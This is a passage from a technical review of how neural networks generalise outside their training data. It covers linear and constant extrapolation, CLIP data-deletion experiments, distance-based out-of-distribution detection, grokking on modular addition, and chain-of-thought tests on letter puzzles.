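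Domingos also suggests that his theorem helps explain why performance can drop quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example. I don't think it does, because the path kernel doesn't necessarily decrease with distance.

For a linear model, Domingos notes, the path kernel is x · x′, which grows without limit as x moves outward in the direction of x′. The peaks of a sine wave can also all be close together under a path kernel, however far apart they are in input space.

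Courtois and colleagues tested how well such learning generalises by training a network to fill in the outlines of shapes. It was almost perfect on shapes like those in training, but on a more complicated outline its answer overlapped with the correct one by only 51%. However, one specially designed network in the same study did learn, by gradient descent, an exact rule that held for unfamiliar inputs.

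Guo and colleagues trace these failures more specifically to inputs whose gradients ∇f(x) point in directions that the gradients of the training examples did not cover. An input could be far from the training data in pixel space and still have a gradient in a covered direction, or be close to the data and have one outside those directions.

### Three ways to continue beyond the data

Suppose several models learn y = x² from closely spaced examples between −3 and 3, and we then test them at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100.

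| Behaviour outside the data | Calculation | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay to zero (Laplace kernel) | 9 × e^(−7) | 0.008 |
| Return to the best constant guess | Average of x² between −3 and 3 | 3 |
| Straight-line continuation | 9 + 6 × 7 | 51 |

Decay to zero and return to a constant are closely related. If you subtract the average from the training values before fitting the Laplace kernel and add it back afterwards, the prediction fades to that average, 3, instead of 0.

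Outside the training data, a plain ReLU network's predictions typically follow straight lines. Each unit in the first layer is zero on one side of a boundary and linear on the other, and training has no examples outside the data from which to place more boundaries there. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the network's last linear piece as extending indefinitely. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of an infinitely wide two-layer network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, with an error that shrinks like 1/t at distance t. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines explained over 99% of the variance in predictions outside the training range. Such networks can extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data cover every direction, but they fail on most curved functions.

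A small change to the architecture can stop this growth. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean from a layer's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which removes information about how large the numbers are overall. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps its expected output bounded, however distant the input. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In small networks trained on straight lines, parabolas and sine waves, outputs quickly levelled off outside the data if the network had a normalisation step and continued the local trend if it did not. A bounded output can still be wrong, for example when the true function is x², which grows without limit.

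In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of image and text networks tend to return to a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant, which they call the *optimal constant solution*, is the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each one a probability of 10%.

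Kang and colleagues used eight datasets with test inputs that differed from the training data in noise, style or source. They measured each difference much as Ben-David and colleagues did, by how well a small classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The better the classifier did, the closer the networks' predictions were, on average, to the constant. This trend is therefore across datasets rather than individual inputs. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

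Kang and colleagues looked for the cause inside networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the representations lined up less well with the directions that the next layer's weights respond to. The signal shrank from layer to layer, so the output depended mostly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When they calculated what the later layers would output with no signal at all, the result was close to the optimal constant.

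This tendency can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess has an average reward of −3.5, so a network that reverts to the best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs will abstain.

These findings are compatible with the straight-line predictions because the inputs are far from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outward without limit, which makes the signal in a ReLU network grow. Rotating a digit or turning a photograph into a sketch keeps the pixel values within their usual range, and the signal can shrink.

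As with Goodman's emeralds, the training data don't determine which continuation is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes networks that learn sin x between −π and π. Whether they continue it as a repeating wave or as a polynomial depends on how their designers transform the input x. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial for sin x stays within 0.007 of the correct value in the training range, but at 2π, where sin x is 0, it gives 11.9.

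## How accuracy changes with distance from the training data

A network that continues a trend in a straight line, or falls back on a constant, is wrong only where the true answer departs from that line or constant. How fast accuracy drops with distance therefore depends on the task as well as the network, so it has to be measured. The most informative measurements come from two experiments on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The same research group ran both, and the second led them to reject much of what they had concluded from the first.

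### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, scored each test image t by its *nearest-neighbour similarity* to a training set D:

s(t) = the largest value of cos(h(t), h(x)) over all images x in D.

Here h is the representation from a CLIP model used only for measuring. A score near 1 means that the training set contains the test image or a near-copy.

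They trained other CLIP models on LAION images and tested them on 50,889 sketches of objects from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. CLIP can classify a sketch without further training by comparing the sketch's vector with the vectors of captions that name each category. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest-neighbour similarity was around 0.38, and up to 69% when it was close to 1. Accuracy also rose with similarity on the other test sets, including photographs of celebrities and birds.

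The correlation between similarity and accuracy might have another cause. A clear drawing of a common object is easy to recognise, and it is also more likely to have a close match on the web. To rule this out, the researchers changed the training data and kept the test images the same. They deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images from a set of about 200 million LAION images and retrained CLIP each time. Deleting the images most similar to the sketches reduced accuracy on sketches much more than deleting images at random, while deleting the least similar ones did little harm. A model trained on only the 100 million images closest to six ImageNet-style test sets had the same average accuracy on them, 50.7%, as a model trained on all 200 million.

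Those deletions were too crude to isolate the effect of very close matches, so the main experiment used ImageNet to set a similarity limit for each sketch. Any LAION image more similar to the sketch than its nearest ImageNet training image was deleted. For example, if the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a teapot had a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image above 0.6 was deleted. This removed 8.3 million of the 201 million images in the set, which also included ImageNet's own training images. Every sketch was then as far from its nearest training image as it is from ImageNet.

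Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get about 14% on the sketches. Distance to the nearest training image can't explain this gap of 31 percentage points between the two models, because it is the same for both.

The number of fairly similar images may explain more. After the deletions, the LAION set still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a sketch was more than 90% of the permitted maximum. ImageNet has 131,000, so CLIP had 68 times as many examples just below that maximum.

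### Removing the whole style

Many of the images that remained after the deletions were drawings, including the roughly 12 million renditions mentioned earlier. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images in that style.

They applied the classifiers that had found ImageNet's renditions, with a threshold strict enough that about 98% of the validation images accepted as photographs were photographs. This left 57 million photographs for training. They also built training sets of the same size that contained renditions, and removed images in the wrong style from the test sets. The rendition score below is an average over seven test sets.

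| Training set (57 million images) | Estimated share of renditions | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Close to 0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million renditions swapped in | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million renditions swapped in | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Compared with training on a random web sample, training only on photographs more than halved accuracy on renditions but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. On most of the rendition tests, the photograph-only model had about 40% of the other model's accuracy. Both models improved as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, but this ratio barely changed.

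Still, 17.8% is much better than guessing, which would score at most 0.5% on any of these tests. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

### How both results can hold

The experiments removed different images from CLIP's training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the first removed the most similar images, mainly other sketches of dogs, and left photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals. CLIP could combine what it learned from the two. The second removed nearly all drawings, so CLIP had to generalise from photographs to sketches after seeing almost no drawings.

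Accuracy fell by 5 points in the first experiment and 22 in the second. (The 44.8% and the 17.8% aren't directly comparable, since the first model had more than three times as many training images and took only one of the seven rendition tests.)

The similarity threshold in the first experiment was probably also too lenient, because the nearest ImageNet image to a sketch is presumably often one of ImageNet's few thousand renditions. In such cases, the rule deleted a LAION drawing only if it was closer to the sketch than another drawing was. Yet when the researchers removed those renditions from ImageNet and retrained an image classifier, its accuracy on the rendition tests did not change significantly. Millions of looser neighbours improve accuracy a great deal, whereas a single near neighbour in the same style doesn't seem to help much.

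In the follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP does well on renditions largely because it has trained on renditions. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of covering a style from the effect of distance to individual training images, because removing every drawing also increases the distance from each sketch to its nearest neighbour. Separating the two might be impossible in practice, since few things resemble a sketch as closely as another sketch. The results do rule out any account in which accuracy depends only on the distance to the nearest training example.

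### Accuracy on the line

The 14% expected of an ImageNet model comes from a regularity that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented in *Accuracy on the Line*. If we plot each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on a familiar one, the points lie close to a straight line for many shifts. Miller and colleagues found this for satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of ImageNet, across different architectures, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a set of tissue images.

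The line provides a baseline. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that it predicts for a model with familiar accuracy a, the model's *effective robustness* is

(accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on the familiar test).

For CLIP after the 8.3 million deletions, the difference is 44.8 − 14, or about 31 percentage points. The subtraction matters because a model can do better on sketches just by being a better classifier overall.

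A line like this compares many models on one pair of test sets. It is not an accuracy curve, because it doesn't show which test items a given model gets wrong or how far those items are from the model's training data.

The follow-up experiment suggests that CLIP's high effective robustness on renditions comes largely from having renditions in its training data, rather than from the fundamentally better way of learning that its robustness once seemed to indicate. On unusual photographs, CLIP models had similar effective robustness whichever part of LAION they had trained on. On renditions, the model trained only on photographs had much lower effective robustness than the others and was far closer to ImageNet models.

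Some later work supports the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted images. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on images altered by gradually increasing amounts and again found that the two accuracies rose together. Larger models in one family lost less accuracy, but their higher accuracy on familiar images explained this. With familiar accuracy held constant, model size had a correlation of −0.36 with shifted accuracy.

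The slope can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, are enough to cause this. A model can fit a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the right answer, and those features may behave differently in the new data.

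The strength of the correlation between performance on familiar and shifted data also depends on the shift. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, tested 14 models on eight collections of drug-like molecules. Holding out molecules whose core ring structure, or *scaffold*, is absent from training is a common way to make a test hard. Here it was barely harder than a random split, and the correlation was about 0.9. When they grouped molecules by overall chemical similarity and held out whole groups, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Picking the best model on familiar data therefore worked well when the shift was mild and much less well when it was harder.

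Models' accuracy on one dataset may correlate well with their accuracy on another, yet predict only how they rank there. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* compares vision models on eleven datasets besides ImageNet and finds that ImageNet results can predict which models will do best on them, but not how accurate those models will be.

### Flagging inputs by distance

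If accuracy tends to fall with distance from the training data, a system could measure how far each new input is from that data and flag distant ones for human help.

A *k-nearest-neighbour* detector scores an input by its average distance to the k closest training examples. With cosine similarity, the score is 1 minus the average similarity. When k is 1, the score is 1 minus the nearest-neighbour similarity from the CLIP experiment.

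A *Mahalanobis* detector measures how far the input's representation z lies from the average training representation μ, and counts each direction in units of its own spread:

d(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training representations. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A point 10 units from the average along the first coordinate is at distance 1, while a point only 5 units away along the second is at distance 5.

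A single average is a poor reference point when the training data form separate clusters, because a point halfway between two clusters can be close to the average but far from every example. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) addresses this problem for networks that model the interactions between atoms. The method fits several clusters for each chemical element and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. Each cluster's threshold is the median distance of its training examples plus three standard deviations. The method adds little computation because the network has already computed the representation.

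The usual measure of a detector is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Such scores are reliable only if the test data are correctly labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a test on scanned documents in which three distance detectors scored 0.63, 0.56 and 0.33. The test labelled memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on memos. The third detector correctly ranked them as more familiar than the other documents, which lowered its score.

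*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that out-of-distribution detectors test whether a representation is unusual, not whether the input came from a different distribution. Training a network to tell dogs from teapots doesn't require it to keep the information that separates a live dog from a bronze statue of one, so the two may have the same representation. The best distance measure also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

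Distance is also little help in choosing which of several networks to trust. Rainey and colleagues compared their 50 copies of a radar classifier and found that copies for which more test images counted as familiar were significantly more accurate on only one set of images. Even on that set, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.36.

### A test on vulnerable code

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, asked whether distance from the training data can predict errors in a demanding task. They collected 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and the same function after a programmer had fixed it. A classifier had to identify the vulnerable functions, and guessing would be right half the time.

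The study's 845 test pairs included some that resembled the training data and three kinds that didn't: new repair patterns, software projects absent from training, and flaws disclosed in 2024, later than the training data. The study measured distances with CodeBERT, a network pre-trained on code, and tried each of its layers with several detectors.

The best detector used only the nearest neighbour and reached an average AUROC of 0.739 across the three kinds of shift, compared with 0.547 for a simplified Mahalanobis distance. Averaging over more neighbours made detection worse, which suggests that a fragment counts as familiar if it matches even one training example. The best representation came from the third of CodeBERT's 12 layers, before fine-tuning on the task and after *whitening*, which removes correlations between coordinates and gives them equal variance. Without whitening, the best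 score was 0.710. Since 0.739 is the best result from a large set of combinations, it may be slightly too high.

They then sorted the test fragments by distance into ten equal groups. A version of CodeBERT fine-tuned for the task classified 83.4% of the nearest group correctly and 47.9% of the furthest, which is no better than guessing. Distance was much less useful for predicting individual errors, because most fragments lie between these two groups, where correct and incorrect answers are thoroughly mixed. A randomly chosen error was further from the training data than a randomly chosen correct answer only 59.3% of the time.

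Accuracy depended on the kind of shift as well as its size. The 2024 flaws were furthest from the training data, at an average distance of 0.705, and the classifier got 57.4% of them right. Fragments from new projects were closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy was only 51.7%. Accuracy was also low, at 54.2%, for flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, although their average distance was only 0.566. It was 72.2% at a similar distance, 0.546, for flaws in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. Ievtushenko and colleagues call high distance "necessary but not sufficient" for severe errors, but their own results for these flaws cast doubt on whether it is necessary.

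Being close to the training data can even cause errors if the nearby examples have a label that is wrong for the new item. A repaired function, for example, looks almost the same as the vulnerable one. The researchers ranked repaired fragments by how much closer they were to vulnerable training examples than to repaired ones, and the share of false alarms rose from 9.4% in the lowest tenth to 58.8% in the highest. This is the expected result if a learned response spreads to nearby items whether or not it is correct for them. In that case, a transfer curve can show strong transfer even as accuracy falls.

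### New materials that turn out to be familiar

Researchers in other sciences often define an out-of-distribution test by a rule that seems sensible to an expert. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 700 such tests. Most of the analysis concerned formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In a typical test, a model was trained only on compounds without a particular element, then used to make predictions for compounds containing it.

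Most of these tests were easy. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. In one database, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. Both methods describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a left-out element can fall between ones in the training data. A language model that read each element as a separate token usually did worst. How far an element is from the training data depends on how the model represents it.

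Li and colleagues then compressed the models' representations to two dimensions and counted a test compound as outside the training data if few training compounds were nearby. In one test, models trained on simpler compounds were tested on compounds of five or more elements. Earlier work had presented success on this test as an emergent ability of large models. By Li and colleagues' measure, 92% of the compounds in this test were inside the region covered by the training data.

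With oxygen left out of training, 87% of the oxygen compounds in one database lay outside the region covered by the training data. R² was close to 0 for these compounds and above 0.9 for the rest. More training data didn't reduce the error in such cases and sometimes increased it. When Li and colleagues increased the training set for the hydrogen test from 10,000 to a million compounds, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold.

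Balestriero and colleagues used the corners of a cube to show that compressing data to two dimensions can make an outlying point look surrounded, so the 92% is a rough figure. The density of nearby training compounds also predicted errors only on average.

In a more recent experiment, *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, Xiao and Tadano (2026) changed the training data directly and again left out one element at a time. They used a network pre-trained on crystals to calculate, for each element, the direction in which the average representation moves as a compound contains more of that element. They treated elements with similar directions as neighbours. Copper's six nearest neighbours are silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium.

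They then removed all compounds containing the left-out element's six nearest neighbours, while keeping the training set at 10,000 compounds. The average error rose by 100 to 110 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Removing six elements further down the ranking changed the error by less than 5. The decision-tree methods in Li and colleagues' study had errors of 65 to 70 on familiar compounds from the same database.

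Removing the nearest examples hurt accuracy far more here than in the first CLIP experiment, probably because Xiao and Tadano removed whole families of compounds. That is closer to removing every drawing than to removing the best matches for each sketch. Their ranking worked better than one based on standard chemical properties, and it required no formation energies.

### The ruler is also a learned space

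Nearly all of these distances come from a neural network, which creates a risk of circularity. Suppose a CLIP model can't recognise an odd sketch. It may place the sketch's representation far from everything else, and a second CLIP model may well misclassify the sketch for the same reason. The sketch's difficulty would then cause both the low similarity and the misclassification.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their similarity measure against a larger CLIP model. The two models' nearest-neighbour similarities to ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the sketches, and between 0.80 and 0.93 across six test sets. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports similar agreement, at least 0.83, when three CLIP models ranked whole datasets by distance using images alone, but distances based on captions were unstable.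 These checks show that the choice of CLIP model matters little, but models trained in the same way could make the same errors.

Ievtushenko and colleagues used distances computed with CodeBERT to predict the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder, a separately trained language model with over 50 times as many weights. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the furthest, although its average confidence hardly changed. The AUROC for individual errors was only 0.556, so the distances only weakly predicted another network's errors.

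Chemists can measure how similar two molecules are without a learned representation by counting the substructures they share. *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* describes a competition to predict which molecules bind to certain proteins. Performance was highest on new combinations of familiar building blocks, lower on unfamiliar blocks around a familiar core, and lowest when the core was unfamiliar too. Average similarity to the training molecules, measured by shared substructures, fell in the same order, so the decline is not just a product of how learned representations measure distance. However, *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* points out that a truly novel compound has almost no substructures in common with the training set, so its similarity is close to zero and gives little idea of how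 far away it is.

The shape of the curve also depends on how distance is measured. Accuracy on sketches rose from 35% to 69% as similarity went from 0.38 to 1, but those similarity units have no meaning outside one CLIP model. Stretching part of the scale could turn a steep early fall in accuracy into a steady one. Shepard's method limits such rescaling by requiring all the distances to fit into a few dimensions, but none of these accuracy studies has a comparable constraint. The studies are evidence that accuracy declines with distance, but they can't establish that the decline is exponential.

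Experiments that delete training data are the best protection against circularity, because they change the distance to a test item without changing the item. The CLIP follow-up adds further protection because people labelled the examples used to train its CLIP-based classifiers, which then separated photographs from drawings across millions of images. When two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

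## Rules that hold far from the training examples

In the studies of CLIP, vulnerable code and new materials, accuracy usually fell as test items got farther from the training data. A network that has learned the rule behind the right answers should avoid this decline, because it can apply the rule to any input the rule covers. Similarly, someone who can do long multiplication can multiply a pair of numbers unlike any they have seen before.

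In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for a learned rule to hold far from the training examples. The network must be able to represent the rule, and the training data must determine which rule it is. The function |x| consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, and a ReLU network can represent it exactly. If the training range includes the corner, the network continues both lines correctly at any distance. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight lines, but a network trained on three teeth has no information about the other 47.

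### Addition on a circle

*Modular addition*, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, is the best-understood case of a network learning a rule. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables of such operations. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers left some cells of each table out of training and used them as the test. When trained on half the table for division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training cells right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the missing cells until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement *grokking*.

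Copying the answer from the most similar training example gives the wrong result in an addition table. The training sums most similar to a + b share one of its numbers in the same position, but the other number differs, so their answers are never equal to a + b.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The trained network works in three steps:

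1. It gives each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the number by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

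With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 3.19° apart. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37.

A single circle scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one. This network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The other circles put the numbers in different orders. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

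When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. The distances in this learned space come from the rule for addition, since the symbols had no meaningful distances before training.

The rule developed more gradually than the jump in accuracy suggests. The network first memorised the training sums. The circles then grew stronger while the network still relied on memorised answers. Finally, *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, so it can't be essential in every case.

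Multiplication seemed to work differently, because networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking at the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the numbers except zero. To multiply 2 by 6, write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵ = 5. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies mattered, and the network turned out to be multiplying by adding exponents. Different training settings can still produce different mechanisms for the same sums, according to earlier work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

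A late jump in accuracy does not prove that a network has learned a rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced similar delays on images, language and molecules, and eliminated the delay on arithmetic tables. Networks also don't learn a rule for every table. Those trained by Power and colleagues never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when they had trained on 95% of the cells.

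These experiments also provide little evidence about generalisation far from the training data. The missing cells were a random sample from the same table, so the test distribution matched the training distribution. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each number was the first term in about 34 training sums. The network has no representation for a number that wasn't in its training data, and it can't add modulo 127. The result still shows that a network can learn a rule that doesn't depend on resemblance to particular examples, at least within a closed set of inputs.

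### Far away but already determined

A query can be far from the training data and still have an answer that the data determine. For example, a calendar for January is enough to work out the weekday 7,000 days later. A nearby query can also have an answer that the data don't determine, such as whether it will rain on 1 February, given a record of January's weather.

Rocha and colleagues built a test that separates the two conditions. Their target function was sin(x² + y²), which rises and falls in rings around the origin. They trained networks on 1,200 points in a quarter-ring between radius 1 and 2.2, then tested their predictions between radius 2.2 and 4.

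Let u = x² + y². The function repeats whenever u increases by 2π (about 6.28), and the training points cover u from 1 to 4.84. Anyone who knows the period can therefore find some of the distant values from the matching training points.

| Radius of the query | u | Do the data and the period determine the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 to 2.70 | 4.84 to 7.28 | No |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | 7.28 to 11.12 | Yes |
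| 3.34 to 3.68 | 11.12 to 13.57 | No |
| 3.68 to 4.00 | 13.57 to 16 | Yes |

The determined bands contained 56.3% of the queries. These queries were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. A detector based on nearest-neighbour distance abstained on both groups and ranked the determined queries as more doubtful. Disagreement among six separately trained networks, another common sign of uncertainty, was misleading in the same way. The networks did badly on both groups, with errors of 4.43 and 4.21 on a function that stays between −1 and 1.

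The size of the gap between 1.16 and 0.82 depends on where the queries stop. If they had stopped at radius 3.68, the two averages would have been about 0.83 and 0.79. But the bands would still have alternated, so no distance threshold could have separated them.

Whether a query can be answered also depends on what the learner assumes. With no assumptions, the training points determine nothing outside their ring, as Goodman's emerald example shows. A learner that knows the period can answer 56% of the queries, and one that knows the whole formula can answer all of them.

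Rocha and colleagues recovered the whole formula with a program that searched combinations of a fixed set of operations. Its error on the determined queries was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is only rounding error. But they had included sine in the set. Without it, the search returned a wrong formula that fitted the training points much less closely.

Neural networks with sine units fitted the training points 10 to 100 times more closely than ReLU networks did, but their errors at new radii were still between 1.10 and 1.31. So a very close fit to the training data does not reliably show that a network has found the rule.

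A network can also have only part of a rule, and so generalise in one direction but not another. In another test the target was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and the researchers built a set of networks that received only r. Their error stayed at about 0.05 at new angles, since the angle couldn't affect the output, but it was 4.88 at new radii, twice that of ordinary networks.

From cases like these, Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it executes a structure equivalent to the one that generated the data, though they acknowledge that they haven't proved this. This requirement seems too strict for some tasks, such as modular addition. The network's scores match the ideal cosines only approximately (the formula explains 95% of their variance), but the network is correct whenever the right answer scores highest, so small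 errors don't matter. They matter much more when the output is a continuous quantity, or when each step of a long calculation uses the previous result.

### Writing programs unlike those in training

Networks don't always find a rule that holds far from their training examples. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Training Distribution* using short arithmetic programs. They generated about 7 million programs with up to six operations each, such as addition, division, sines and square roots. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced all of them. They controlled the whole training set, so they could measure how far each test program was from it.

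They used a *semantic* distance, which compares the shapes of the programs' graphs, and a *syntactic* distance, which compares how the code is put together. For each distance, they trained a network on programs from the central 80% of the space and tested it on new programs from inside and outside that region.

| Distance used to divide the programs | Solved at first attempt, inside | Solved at first attempt, outside |
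|---|---|---|
| Semantic (what the program does) | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Syntactic (how the code is built) | 18.8% | 13.0% |

In this task, the network's input is a behaviour and its output is code. Unfamiliar behaviour did not affect accuracy, but unfamiliar code reduced it by about 30% in relative terms. Larger networks did better in every condition, but the gap for unfamiliar code persisted.

Voigt and colleagues trained networks on samples of programs chosen for variety in behaviour, in code, or in both. When they tested a network on a sample chosen by a different criterion, the programs it solved were on average closer to the training data than those it failed to solve. There was virtually no difference in distance on the test set varied in both respects, where nearly every program had a close neighbour in the training data.

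They call this kind of success "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", meaning that the network fills in between known examples instead of building a solution from first principles. The result for unfamiliar behaviour doesn't fit that description well. The comparison of solved and unsolved programs, unlike the CLIP experiments, also doesn't separate distance from difficulty. Programs far from the training data may simply be harder, and the researchers didn't check this by deleting a test program's neighbours and retraining.

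The networks were small, with at most eight layers, and wrote their programs without intermediate reasoning. Voigt and colleagues suggest that high scores on public coding tests often reflect the same filling-in, because commercial training sets are so large that almost any test problem closely resembles an example in them. That is plausible, but their experiment can't test it.

### Reasoning one step at a time

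Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If each step applies a rule, a model should be able to combine familiar steps in new ways. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this with puzzles about strings of letters.

The puzzles used two operations. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Models trained from scratch learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string. The last column below shows how much editing the output needed to be correct, from 0 to 1.

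| Example of what training covered | Example of the test | Whole chain correct | Editing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift | Shift–shift, new strings | 100% | 0 |
| Shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | Rotate–rotate | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Shift–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 0.17 |
| Shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 0% | 0.30 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The last two rows are weak evidence for this, because the training data in those examples never include "rotate". Nothing in the data determines what the word means, so even a perfect reasoner would fail. Shifting twice by 13 places also restores the original string, so a model could learn to give the right final answer by copying its input.

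The second row is a fairer test, since the models had seen both operations in both positions. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost never the correct final answer. When they were trained on shift–rotate and tested on rotate–shift, every intermediate string was wrong but every final answer was right, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. The models had evidently learned whole routines instead of two operations that they could recombine.

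That is a real failure, but the training data contained only three combinations, and a model can fit them just as well by learning three fixed routines as by learning the operations separately. The models also learned the new combination quickly when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them on data in which about one example in 6,700 used it. The researchers take this as further evidence that models depend on similar examples, but it could equally mean that the models had very little left to learn.

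Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to bring the length back to four. The pattern was similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and for two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, that the team fine-tuned on the puzzles. The language models' earlier training on ordinary text didn't prevent the failures.

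The paper also proves an upper bound on test error that rises with the difference between the training and test distributions. When the difference is large, this bound, like Ben-David and colleagues', no longer guarantees low error, but the model may still perform well. A model that had learned both operations would make no errors, however different the test strings were.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter puzzles leave out much of the complexity of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies that train commercial models can measure how far a question is from the training data. Their experiments show that a model can write out steps without having learned a general rule, but they don't establish that larger models trained on far more varied problems never learn one.

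### The proofs of 2026

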